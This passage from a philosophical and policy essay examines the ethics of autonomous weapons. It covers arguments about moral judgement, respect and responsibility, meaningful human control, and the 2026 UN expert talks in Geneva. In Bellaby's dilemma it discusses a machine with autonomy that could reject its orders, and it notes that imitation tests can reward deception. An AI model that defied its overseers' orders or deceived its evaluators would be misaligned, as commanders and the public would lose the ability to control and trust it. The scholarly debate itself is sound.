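The philosopher Don Howard accepts Arkin's standard in *In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Systems*. His example of how a robot could do better than soldiers is the American air attack on a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in October 2015. Howard says a drone with Arkin's safeguards would have had the hospital's coordinates and would not have fired unless a person overrode it. He may be right, but only if someone had loaded the coordinates. According to the American military's investigation, the crew took off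 in a hurry without the no-strike list that identified the hospital. A robot launched in the same hurry might not have had the list either, though its designers could have made it refuse to take off without one.

Howard grants that no set of rules covers every situation, so he would add a neural network that learns habits of moral response, much as children do. Arkin objects that such a network could not justify its choices and that its operators could not reliably predict them. Howard replies that people are unpredictable too, and that the justifications they give are rationalisations after the fact. Even if he is right, armies know much less about how a new network will behave than about how soldiers will. To gather some evidence, Howard would have states test each weapon in realistic conditions, under a treaty provision that already requires them to review new weapons. The tests would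 depend on the weapon's job: a missile confined to a set area might only have to distinguish tanks from cars, while a robot sentry at a checkpoint would need much finer distinctions.

Sparrow (2016) argues in *Robots and respect* that comparing robots with actual soldiers sets the wrong standard. A soldier who negligently kills two civilians for every ten combatants cannot excuse himself by pointing out that others kill three. Sparrow argues that we can reasonably expect perfect compliance from soldiers, though they seldom achieve it. He thinks anyone who would send a machine that will foreseeably break the rules must care only about the total number of civilian deaths.

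This argument depends on two senses of "expect", to predict and to demand. A commander who has read the survey cannot predict that a thousand soldiers will all obey the law, but she sends them anyway. She can still demand that they obey it, and punish those who don't. She cannot demand anything of a machine, but she can demand care from the people who build and launch it.

The case for these weapons can also be made without adding up deaths. *Just War and Robots' Killings* (Simpson and Müller 2015) defends using them on the assumptions of just war theory, which does not let gains to some people simply cancel wrongs to others. One might argue, for instance, that a weapon is better for each villager if it lowers the risk to all of them. Sparrow considers a similar argument, that villagers would consent to the weapon because the alternative is worse. He replies that their consent is coerced,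 since the army is making them choose between two threats to their lives. This is a good objection to relying on their consent, but the lower risk would still be a reason to choose the weapon if the army was going to attack anyway.

### The Moral Turing Test

If only behaviour matters, a test should be able to compare a machine's behaviour with a person's. The Moral Turing Test, which Stahl accepted as a possible criterion of moral agency, mainly compares what the machine and the person say. Its inventors, Colin Allen and colleagues, recognised this and suggested a variant in which a judge reads descriptions of what each did and says which acted less morally. The machine passes if the judge does not choose it more often than the person.

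The variant also avoids failing a machine for giving better answers than a person. In a 2024 experiment by Eyal Aharoni and colleagues, 299 American adults rated moral evaluations written by people and by GPT-4, a language model, without knowing which were which. They rated GPT-4's evaluations higher on almost every measure. When the researchers then asked them to identify GPT-4's evaluations, they did better than chance, possibly because those evaluations seemed better. GPT-4 would therefore have failed a test that required its answers to be indistinguishable from a person's.

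But a machine could pass the variant if it behaved slightly better than a person in 99 cases and fired on a wedding in the hundredth. Thomas Arnold and Matthias Scheutz argued in 2016 that tests based on imitation also encourage deception, and that engineers should instead verify how a machine reaches its decisions.

For weapons, the descriptions that the judge reads can also be wrong. If "fired on one combatant" appears in both the weapon's log and the soldier's report, the two acts will seem equally moral, even if the weapon fired on a shepherd. Someone who knows what a combatant is has to establish what happened before the judge can compare the acts.

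### Past success and new cases

Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots?* (2015) compares a hypothetical soldier with a hypothetical autonomous weapon. The soldier has sound moral judgement, but he is slow and makes mistakes about the facts, so he attacks the wrong target 20 per cent of the time. The weapon cannot respond to moral reasons, but it attacks the wrong target only 5 per cent of the time. If those rates will hold in the next operation, it is hard to justify sending the soldier.

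In practice, an army would know only the rates in past operations. Suppose the weapon's 5 per cent holds under familiar conditions but rises to 60 per cent when something important changes, such as the enemy giving up uniforms. If *p* is the share of attacks that take place under changed conditions, the weapon's overall rate of error is:

```
error = 5% × (1 - p) + 60% × p
```

This reaches 20 per cent when *p* is about 27 per cent, so if the soldier's rate stays the same, the weapon is the better choice only when a smaller share of the attacks than that takes place under changed conditions. The soldier might also do worse without uniforms to guide him. But a thousand copies of the weapon would probably all start making the same mistake on the same day, while the mistakes of as many soldiers would vary more.

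So the weapon's record supports trust in new cases only if whatever produced its correct answers will go on picking out the right people. A weapon can sometimes meet this condition without sharing our concept. A mine-detection dog presumably has no idea what a mine is, but it has learned to sit down when it smells explosives. It doesn't need to understand why this response goes with mines, because its handler does. She knows that mines give off traces of explosive, so she can trust the dog in a field where it has never worked. She also knows when not to trust it, for example after shelling has left traces everywhere.

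Something similar may work for a weapon that hunts submarines. Sparrow accepts that when the targets are ships, tanks or aircraft in a defined area, autonomous weapons might distinguish lawful from unlawful targets more reliably than people do. But combatants do not give off anything like explosive vapour. People recognise them by signs such as uniforms and rifles, which vary from place to place, and an enemy who learns which signs a weapon uses will try to avoid showing them.

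A weapon for general use would therefore have to work out new signs when the old ones stopped being reliable. A soldier does this by considering what the signs are evidence of: that someone belongs to an armed force or is taking part in the fighting. A machine that could do the same in many unforeseen situations would have something that played much the same role as the soldier's concept. A weapon that reliably identified the right people as conditions changed could be trusted, but outside narrow settings it is hard to see how it could do this without something close to the concept. Having the concept would not be enough for trust, since the soldier who was wrong 20 per cent of the time had it too.

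### Whether moral judgement needs a rulebook

Other objections do not depend on a weapon's rate of error. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, wanted objections that better technology could never remove. They first argue that machines cannot exercise moral judgement. With the assumption from just war theory that supports it, the argument is:

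1. Whoever decides to kill in war must be able to exercise moral judgement.
2. A machine could exercise moral judgement only if people could codify it, that is, reduce it to an exhaustive list of principles.
3. Moral judgement cannot be codified.
4. So machines cannot exercise moral judgement, and should not decide to kill.

Purves and colleagues rely partly on John McDowell for the third premise. He argued in 1979 that however carefully someone wrote a moral code, there would be cases in which applying it mechanically seemed wrong. Jonathan Dancy goes further and denies that moral judgement depends on general principles at all. Purves and colleagues do not commit to a view of what moral judgement requires instead. It might be consciousness, practical wisdom, or the ability to adjust principles and particular verdicts until they fit together, but they think a programmed machine could have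 none of these.

Philosophical Disquisitions, like The Gradient, objects that this kind of argument ignores machine learning. It adds that the machine might be a detailed simulation of a human brain. Nobody would have to write down the principles of morality in either case.

McDowell's argument is about principles that a person could state and apply mechanically, and it does not show that no program could reach the right verdicts. A defender could reply that a learned network is still a program, so its judgements are codified in its numbers, but this uses "codify" in a different sense. If the word means "state as principles", the second premise is doubtful, and if it means "run as a program", McDowell gives little support to the third. Only a machine like Arkin's governor, which runs on stated principles, is clearly open to the argument.

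### Acting for the right reasons

Purves and colleagues have a second argument, which would apply even to a weapon that never attacked the wrong person:

1. It is wrong, other things being equal, to leave a decision to kill to something that cannot make it for the right reasons.
2. Acting for a reason requires beliefs and desires, or at least an attitude of treating some fact as a reason.
3. Machines cannot have these attitudes.
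4. An autonomous weapon decides whom to kill.
5. So there is a serious objection to using one, even if it kills only legitimate targets.

The first premise draws on just war theory's requirement that people fight with the right intention. Purves and colleagues support it with two imaginary soldiers. One is a racist who kills only lawful targets, but out of hatred. The other is a sociopath who also obeys the rules but cannot appreciate moral reasons. Most people would be uneasy about sending either man to war, and an autonomous weapon resembles the sociopath.

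An obvious objection is that armies already contain soldiers with bad motives and usually cannot identify them. Purves and colleagues reply that accepting a few sociopaths as unavoidable is very different from adopting a policy of sending large numbers of them. That distinction is fair, but part of our unease about the sociopath may come from a suspicion that he will eventually shoot someone he shouldn't. If we were certain that he never would, his motives might seem to matter much less, at least to the people he might have shot.

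A different objection to this view is that a rifle does not act for reasons either. On this view, the difference is that a rifle does not choose its victim. Oddly, this implies that a landmine able to recognise and spare civilians would be open to a moral objection that does not apply to a mine that kills whoever steps on it, because the improved mine would choose whom to kill. Purves and colleagues accept this, but add that the improved mine could still be better overall. They think other considerations can outweigh the objection, so they do not claim that using an autonomous weapon is always wrong.

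The word "choose" is still a problem for the argument. If the weapon chooses only as a thermostat chooses when to turn on the heating, then the people who launch it do the killing, and their reasons may be good. If it chooses as an agent does, it is less clear that it has no reasons. The argument depends on a weapon with enough agency to take the decision away from its commander, but not enough to have reasons of its own. Such weapons may exist, but the premises do not show that they do.

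### Véliz's moral zombies

Carissa Véliz agrees that machines cannot act for moral reasons, and thinks this is because they cannot feel. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, starts from an imaginary creature that philosophers call a zombie. It is physically identical to a person and behaves like one, but has no experiences. A moral zombie would give to charity and betray its friends as we do, without ever feeling sympathy or guilt. Véliz compares algorithms to such creatures, since they can do things that matter morally while apparently feeling nothing. Her argument is roughly this:

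1. A moral agent must be able to respond to moral reasons.
2. A consideration is a reason for someone only if she can understand why it matters and care about it.
3. Understanding what it means to hurt someone requires having felt pain, and caring about anything requires feeling.
4. Algorithms do not feel.
5. So algorithms are not moral agents.

She gives the example of a robot that offers to carry a person's heavy shopping. It behaves helpfully but has no idea what aching arms feel like. In her view, the person's discomfort is not a reason for the robot, which is only following an instruction. She concludes that Moor's explicit and full ethical agents are one category, because identifying ethical problems and responding to them properly requires sentience, the capacity for experiences such as pleasure and pain.

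Véliz admits that she cannot prove that algorithms feel nothing, but she cannot prove it of rocks either. She puts the burden of proof on anyone who says that algorithms are sentient. She also says that people can program an algorithm but cannot persuade it with reasons. That is no longer so clear, since a language model may change its answer when someone gives it a good argument. But it may also change its answer when someone merely rewords the question, so it is uncertain whether the argument persuades it.

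The third premise is the most doubtful. A few people are born unable to feel physical pain, yet they can presumably learn that it is wrong to burn someone. Véliz could answer that they know other kinds of suffering, such as grief and fear, and can understand pain by comparison. This would support only a weaker premise, that a moral agent must have felt something bad.

Even if she is right, her argument affects some military terms more than others. Someone who had never suffered might well miss part of what "cruel" means, but it is harder to see what they would miss about "member of the armed forces", a status that depends on enlistment, not on anyone's feelings.

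### Respect for the person attacked

Sparrow calls ethics "a realm of meanings". To tell whether a killing is murder, an agent must apply concepts such as intention and justice, which he thinks computers will not manage for the foreseeable future. He also argues that a list of rules for separating murder from other killings would not capture why murder is a great evil. Understanding that requires understanding how murder is connected to responses such as grief, horror and remorse. A machine that sorted killings perfectly would therefore lack part of the concept of murder. This would not by itself make the machine dangerous, because Sparrow's point is about the meaning of its verdicts rather than their correctness.

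His main objection to autonomous weapons is that they fail to respect the people they kill. He takes it from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who held that even in war, whatever we intentionally do to a person must be aimed at him as a person. A soldier who asks whether the man in front of her is a combatant acknowledges that he might have a right not to be attacked. When a weapon selects him, nobody seems to have considered him.

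*Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons*, published in The Strategy Bridge, compares autonomous weapons to a machine judge. A defendant can appeal to a human judge's sympathies and ask her to look beyond the letter of the law, but such an appeal would have no effect on a machine. A soldier cannot plead with an incoming shell either, so this problem is not unique to autonomous weapons. The comparison fits best at close range, where the target might otherwise have pleaded with the person aiming at him.

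Sparrow sees a similar difficulty in his own argument, which works best if the robot does the killing. A robot that is not a moral agent may be only a tool, and the relationship that matters would then be between the target and the officer who launched the weapon. That officer does not know whom the weapon will kill, but neither does an officer who fires a cruise missile at a set of coordinates. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, likewise observe that critics have struggled to explain why it should matter whether a person or a machine kills a soldier.

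Sparrow therefore appeals to convention. Mutilating an enemy's corpse is wrong because it expresses contempt for him, even though it causes him no suffering, and what counts as mutilation depends partly on custom. Sparrow cites a survey that found strong public hostility to letting robots kill people. He interprets this hostility as a widely shared belief that sending a robot to kill someone treats him like vermin. If people do share that belief, an officer who sends a robot shows disrespect, whatever she privately feels.

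Sparrow admits that resting the case on custom makes it weaker than critics of the weapons would like, though he thinks it is strong enough to justify a ban. Customs can change, and people who got used to autonomous weapons might stop finding them insulting. The survey can also be read differently, since people may be hostile because they expect robots to make mistakes. The argument has the advantage of not depending on the weapons being indiscriminate. In *Robots as “Evil Means”?* (2016), Sparrow notes that people often condemn a type of weapon as indiscriminate, but that even landmines can be used discriminately if an army fences and marks the minefield.

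### Bellaby's dilemma

Ross Bellaby, who teaches politics at the University of Sheffield, thinks autonomous weapons are unacceptable however much independence they have. In *Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions?* (2021), he distinguishes a machine that acts autonomously from one that has autonomy. The first acts without supervision but within limits set by its programming, even if it has learned much of its behaviour. A machine with autonomy could examine its own principles, reject them and adopt others. Engineers such as Arkin claim to be building only the first kind, since Arkin says he does not use "autonomy" to mean free will.

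According to Bellaby, a machine of the limited kind cannot be responsible for the deaths it causes, so people must be. He assigns responsibility by asking whether someone had a duty of care, knew or should have known what might happen, and made a decision that helped to cause it. On these tests, senior officers and politicians bear the most responsibility, programmers less, and the soldier who presses the launch button hardly any, because the weapon would behave the same way whoever pressed it. But as the weapon learns, its decisions become harder for those at the top to predict or control, and they would have to accept blame, and perhaps punishment, for choices they could not have foreseen.

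A machine with autonomy might take responsibility for itself, but it could also disagree with its orders. If its makers prevented that, it would no longer have autonomy. Bellaby concludes that a machine with autonomy would be too unpredictable to use as a weapon.

Neither half of the dilemma is decisive. Commanders already answer for soldiers they cannot fully control. A commander who knows that a weapon misidentifies one target in twenty has foreseen the risk, even if she cannot say which targets it will get wrong. If she has no idea how often it errs, she can decline to launch it. Soldiers also have autonomy, and Bellaby says that armies expect them to refuse unjustified orders, yet armies can rely on most of them most of the time. An autonomous machine might be far less predictable than a soldier, but that would be because its values were unfamiliar or unstable, not simply because it could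 think for itself.

### Which objections concern meaning

The racist soldier knows what a combatant is, and a man who mutilates a corpse knows that it was a person. The objections about right reasons and respect can therefore apply to people who share all our concepts, so giving a weapon those concepts would not answer the objections. Bellaby's dilemma, which concerns agency and control, would become more serious if a machine understood its orders well enough to reject them.

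The doubts about new cases concern meaning, but mainly extension. They would disappear if engineers could show that a weapon would keep picking out the right people, whatever concept it used. The argument about codifying moral judgement and Sparrow's remarks about murder concern the concept itself. Véliz's objection is about feeling, but it is also about meaning if she is right that nobody can understand what it is to hurt someone without having suffered.

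## Which judgements to encode and which to leave to people

An army could accept every doubt about what a weapon's symbols mean and still put rules into its software, as long as people made the judgements that the software could not. It would have to decide which judgements those were and when people would make them. Suppose a commander checks that no civilians or medics are near an enemy depot, then launches an autonomous weapon at noon against the fuel lorries there. At 12.20, medics set up an aid post beside the gate and spread a sheet with a red cross over its roof. The weapon arrives at 12.30, but the commander made her judgement before the aid post was there.

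### Encoding only the easy terms

In *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons* (2018), the Australian researchers Jason Scholz and Jai Galliott proposed that armies start by encoding the few terms that software can handle. Their "minimally-just" AI would stop a weapon from attacking protected symbols, protected sites and people who signal surrender. They contrast it with maximally just designs, which would have to judge whether any given attack was permissible. People would still choose a minimally just weapon's targets, and its code could only call off an attack.

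In the nineteenth century, states settled much of the emblem's meaning by agreeing that a red cross on a white ground would mark medical services. A camera can pick out its shape, and engineers have little room to disagree about what counts as one. For a protected site, someone enters coordinates before the launch. A list of sites loaded at noon would not include the aid post at the depot, but a detector that kept working during the flight might find the cross on its roof and turn the weapon away.

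The cross is still a proxy, because the law protects medical units for the work they do and the emblem only makes them easier to recognise. If the medics had hidden their post under a camouflage net, the detector would have missed it, but the law would still have protected them. An enemy could also paint crosses on ammunition lorries. Scholz and Galliott expect critics to object that people can fool machine learning and that combatants will abuse protected signs, but they conclude that the moral case for the safeguard holds despite both objections.

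They are right if the alternative is the same attack without the detector. A false cross then costs the attacker a target, and a missed one leaves the medics no worse off than before. But the safeguard may change which attacks an army is willing to make. Suppose that 2 in every 100 attacks of a certain kind would hit an aid post, and that the detector prevents 80 per cent of those mistakes:

```
without detector:  100 attacks × 0.02         = 2 aid posts hit
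with detector:     100 attacks × 0.02 × 0.20  = 0.4
with detector:     500 attacks × 0.02 × 0.20  = 2
```

If an army trusted the detector enough to make five times as many of these attacks, it would hit as many aid posts as before.

Surrender is the hardest item on Scholz and Galliott's list, because people raise their hands in different ways and the gesture may be a trick. Scholz later co-wrote the proposal for surrender beacons. The list leaves out the judgement of whether harm to civilians would be excessive. If a school bus broke down beside the lorries at 12.25, none of the minimal rules would apply, and the only judgement about proportionality would be the commander's from noon. So the narrower the code is, the less time an army can safely leave between her judgement and the strike.

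### Ethics in the specification

Engineers of driverless cars face a similar choice. In *Automated Driving Without Ethics*, Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2023) deny that machines make ethical decisions. They hold that machines "have no semantics" and that the symbols get their meaning only from programmers and users.

Evans and colleagues imagine a coffee machine that takes no coins and decides for itself whom to serve. After a while, people notice that it gives coffee to young men and never to old women. The machine has no notion of age or sex, but its effects mean something to the people in the queue, who can call them discrimination. Evans and colleagues conclude that designers must restrict what such a machine can do, without trying to make it a moral thinker.

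One proposal for self-driving cars divides the designers' task into structural ethics, which covers matters such as whether a manufacturer admits what its car cannot do, and tactical ethics, which covers what the car does when it cannot satisfy everyone's claim to safety. Human experts first list the morally relevant facts in the car's intended setting, such as that a pedestrian is a child. They then write rules for those facts, perhaps that a child's safety comes before a passenger's. Machines built this way should "behave as if they were moral agents" in situations where people expect moral agency.

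Parts of the argument for this proposal are weak. The pixels of a picture cause a network's output, so Evans and colleagues are wrong to say that systems based on statistical learning have no causal link between inputs and outputs, only correlation. The features the network uses may, however, be merely correlated with the property people care about, as with the missing rifle and noncombatant status. The claim that a learned state can't have content of its own is also still disputed. The proposal doesn't depend on either claim, though, because someone who thought a car's symbols had content could still want people to write its rules.

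The method is harder to transfer to weapons. On an open road, a car can usually keep everyone safe, so people's claims rarely conflict. A weapon is built to harm somebody, and it does the least harm when it isn't used. Before its designers could write rules for competing claims, they would have to decide who had a claim against attack, which is the question behind the principle of distinction. The moral expectations also have different sources. Drivers and pedestrians can complain about a bad rule to the government they share, but the villagers beside the depot have no such influence over the army attacking it.

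In a situation the experts did not foresee, a car can often slow down and stop at the roadside. A weapon could turn back or disarm itself, but only if its software could detect that it had left the conditions it was designed for. If the experts had not put aid posts on their list, the software would classify the scene at 12.30 as an ordinary depot.

### Tracing an attack to people

If people supply the moral content, investigators of a bad attack need to find out which people supplied it. St Amant, Brewer and Fields (2018) argue in *Tracing Moral Agency in Robot Behavior*, a technical note for the US Army Research Laboratory, that robots are not moral agents and will not be in the foreseeable future. Their first reason, like Véliz's, is that robots do not care about anything. They add that people would struggle to hold such an agent to account because it would be indifferent to anything done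 to it.

Their other reason concerns identity. Say investigators ask a robot to explain something terrible it is supposed to have done. It might truthfully reply that it is only an exact copy of the robot they want. Or it might be the same machine with newer software, or have made its decision with the help of a remote server that hundreds of other robots use. Engineers would normally correct every copy, but St Amant and colleagues point out that this would amount to blaming robots for what they would have done in other circumstances.

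That is a difficulty for anyone who wants to blame a robot, but much less of one for people who only want to prevent another bad attack, since an airline can ground a whole fleet after one crash without blaming the other aircraft. The difficulty also shows that tracing requires a record of the attack that identifies the copy, its software version and any outside system that contributed to the decision. Without that record, nobody will be able to tell whose choices produced the attack. St Amant and colleagues describe their account of tracing as conceptual and not yet formal.

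They also summarise how the US Army taught soldiers to reason in its *Soldier's Guide* of 2004. A soldier tests each possible course of action in three ways:

- *Rules:* does it break an absolute prohibition, such as the ban on torture?
- *Effects:* do the bad effects outweigh the good?
- *Circumstances:* if two values or rules conflict, does the situation favour one of them?

A program can apply the first test where it is clear what the prohibition covers. The second requires the kind of weighing that divided the two officers over the lorry, and the third requires someone to notice that two values conflict. An army could encode the first and leave the others to the commander, but she would have to finish them before the launch, and at noon nothing about the depot would have given her a reason to weigh an aid post.

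Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, philosophers at Delft in the Netherlands, tried to say what it would take for people to stay in control after that point. Campaigners had been calling for "meaningful human control" over weapons since 2013 without agreeing on what it was. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set two conditions:

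- *Tracking:* the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its surroundings.
- *Tracing:* at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do, and also understands that others may rightly hold that person responsible for its effects.

Neither condition requires anyone to steer the weapon. If the commander would want to spare an aid post, and the weapon turns away when one appears, it has tracked her reason even if she was not supervising it at the time. But a man who approves a strike every ten seconds based on images he cannot interpret has very little control.

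The tracking condition again raises the problem of what the weapon's terms apply to. A weapon whose `NONCOMBATANT` picks out people without visible rifles will follow the commander's reasons until it meets a shepherd carrying a rifle, and it may still follow them in every other respect. The condition therefore identifies the mismatch in meaning that matters for control, which is a difference in what the terms apply to as circumstances change, but it does not offer a way around that mismatch.

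Tracing requires more than a signature. An operator who types his name under a mission, or approves orders that software has checked for consistency, has accepted responsibility on paper but may still have no idea what the weapon's symbols refer to. Often the knowledge will exist but be divided between people. The engineer knows that every combatant in the training pictures carried a rifle, and the commander knows that shepherds in this valley carry them too. With both facts, either could have foreseen the mistake. An army that took tracing seriously would make sure one of them had both before the launch, which means telling commanders what the annotators were asked to label.

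### What existing law asks of people

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, has long held that the people who plan, decide on and carry out an attack bear the legal duties involved and cannot transfer them to a machine. States say much the same. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a December draft from the UN's expert group on lethal autonomous weapons, says that the law imposes obligations on "States, parties to armed conflict and individuals, not on machines".

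The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (August 2026) also calls for new rules, including a ban on weapons designed or used to be "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic fight in which autonomous weapons aimed at people would not pose a significant risk of violations, including against the wounded and those who are surrendering. It would also limit the targets of autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars.

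Other objects become military targets only because of how someone uses them. The ICRC's example is a civilian bus that carries troops for a while, then goes back to carrying civilians before the weapon strikes. The same could happen to the lorries at the depot if they were civilian tankers that the enemy had hired for the week. A tank has no civilian use to return to, so it is much less likely to stop being a military target between the launch and the strike. In effect, the restriction would limit these weapons to target descriptions that apply to a fairly stable set of objects. A target's status could still change before the strike, since a tank's crew can surrender.

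Michael Schmitt, an American scholar of the law of war, argues in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2013) that existing law is enough. He accuses campaigners who wanted a ban of confusing whether a weapon is unlawful in itself with whether a particular use of it is. Existing law already forbids using an undiscriminating weapon in a town, but doesn't ban it in an empty desert. People remain answerable because they decide to launch the weapon.

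Schmitt thinks people can encode even judgements of proportionality. Armed forces already have methods for estimating collateral damage, and he sees no reason why software could not apply them. To account for military advantage, people could set in advance the most civilian harm they would accept for each kind of target, keep that limit cautious and adjust it as the campaign went on.

This would put the evaluative judgement where both Schmitt and the ICRC think it belongs. The weakness is that the limit has to be adjusted when circumstances change. Suppose that at noon the commander allows some risk to the neighbouring houses because the enemy needs the fuel for an attack that evening. At 12.15 the enemy cancels the attack. Nothing has changed for the houses or the people in them, but destroying the fuel is now worth much less, so the limit set at noon is too high. Someone has to learn of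 the cancellation and send a new limit to the weapon, which may be out of contact.

The Pentagon's directive of January 2023 requires autonomous weapons to complete their attacks within a time and an area that fit the intentions of the commander and operator. A weapon that cannot do so must stop or request more human input. The directive does not define the "appropriate levels" of human judgment that it requires. American officials have defended this as flexibility, because the right level varies by weapon and situation. The review that the White House ordered in July 2026 may change the wording.

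### The Geneva talks of 2026

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) restricts weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately, and 128 states belong to it. Its expert group spent 30 days of formal meetings between 2024 and 2026 on a set of "elements" for a possible agreement on autonomous weapons. The words for the human role changed along the way, and they differ from the American ones:

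| Date | Text | Words |
|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | US directive | "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" |
| December 2025 | Draft of the GGE on LAWS | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" |
| August 2026 | ICRC, describing the July draft | "human judgement and control" |
| September 2026 | Türkiye's delegate, describing the nearly final text | "control and human judgment" |

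None of them contains the word "meaningful". In early 2026, one delegation asked for a ban on systems that did not allow meaningful human control or its "context-appropriate" equivalent, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, a newsletter by campaigners who follow the talks. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists a side event on 1 September about "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'".

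The new word order may matter too. In "human judgement and control", the adjective can cover both nouns, but in "control and human judgment" it covers only the second. A state could argue that the new wording lets the weapon's own software supply the control, as long as a person supplies the judgement. That reading would give armies more leeway, but nothing the chair said about the final text endorses it.

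The December draft says most about what should happen after launch. It would have people limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks, and would require that someone can deactivate the weapon in time or that it can disable itself. Short missions greatly reduce the chance that something protected will arrive at the target. If that chance is 4 per cent in any hour, and the hours are independent, it is about 2 per cent over half an hour and 62 per cent over a day. But these limits can't rule out an arrival. The aid post appeared within half an hour and inside any area the commander would have drawn, so the weapon would still need to detect it, or someone would need to call off the attack.

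Under another measure in the draft, a weapon must not be able to modify its mission parameters "significantly" without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". A classifier that kept learning in flight could start applying `COMBATANT` to people whom nobody had in mind at the launch, and the commander's approval would then cover a use of the term that she had never seen. Whether a change is significant is itself a matter of judgement. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the session of 3 September, the chair had switched to "material" throughout the text because words such as "substantially" were ambiguous. "Material" does not seem much easier to encode.

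On the last day, 4 September, the chair put on record how the group understood its description of an autonomous weapon. According to the United Nations transcript, whether a system fits the description depends on what it "is capable of", regardless of what its designers built it for. The chair also distinguished, much as the American directive does, between a specific group of targets that people have selected and a category whose members the weapon finds for itself.

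Türkiye's delegate then said the country was agreeing on the understanding that the text's references to control and human judgment set no legal standard beyond existing law and do not require constant direct human control. The delegate added that the text would not prevent a weapon from acting by itself within parameters a human had already authorised. With work unfinished, the chair proposed to stop the clock and meet again that evening. The experts adopted the report overnight, which is why its official date is 4 September, although *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times, gives the 5th.

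Reuters reported that Washington had sought flexibility in the text, including on human judgment, and that the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots thought the text had been "substantially diluted" in the last hours. Austria's delegate made a similar complaint the following week, according to the United Nations' transcript of the preparatory meeting, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Russia's delegate called human control an important means of complying with the law, but wanted each state to decide on its forms and methods. Under that approach, two armies could both promise human control and mean quite different things by it.

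The text is not legally binding, and the experts left the convention's review conference in November to decide what to do with it. Many states wanted a treaty. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly had asked for the elements to be finished "with a view to future negotiations", and in October 2026, 163 states in one of its committees backed a call for negotiations. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), issued with two other groups on 12 November, called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol.

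The conference ended early on 21 November with a two-year mandate. Some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", so the states agreed to "develop" an instrument instead, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The United States and Russia opposed binding rules. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that the experts will also recommend whether the instrument should be binding.

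The ICRC said the conference had missed an opportunity and repeated its call for a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that directly target people. If states banned the second kind, no programmer would have to define "combatant" for an autonomous weapon, because no such weapon could lawfully target people.
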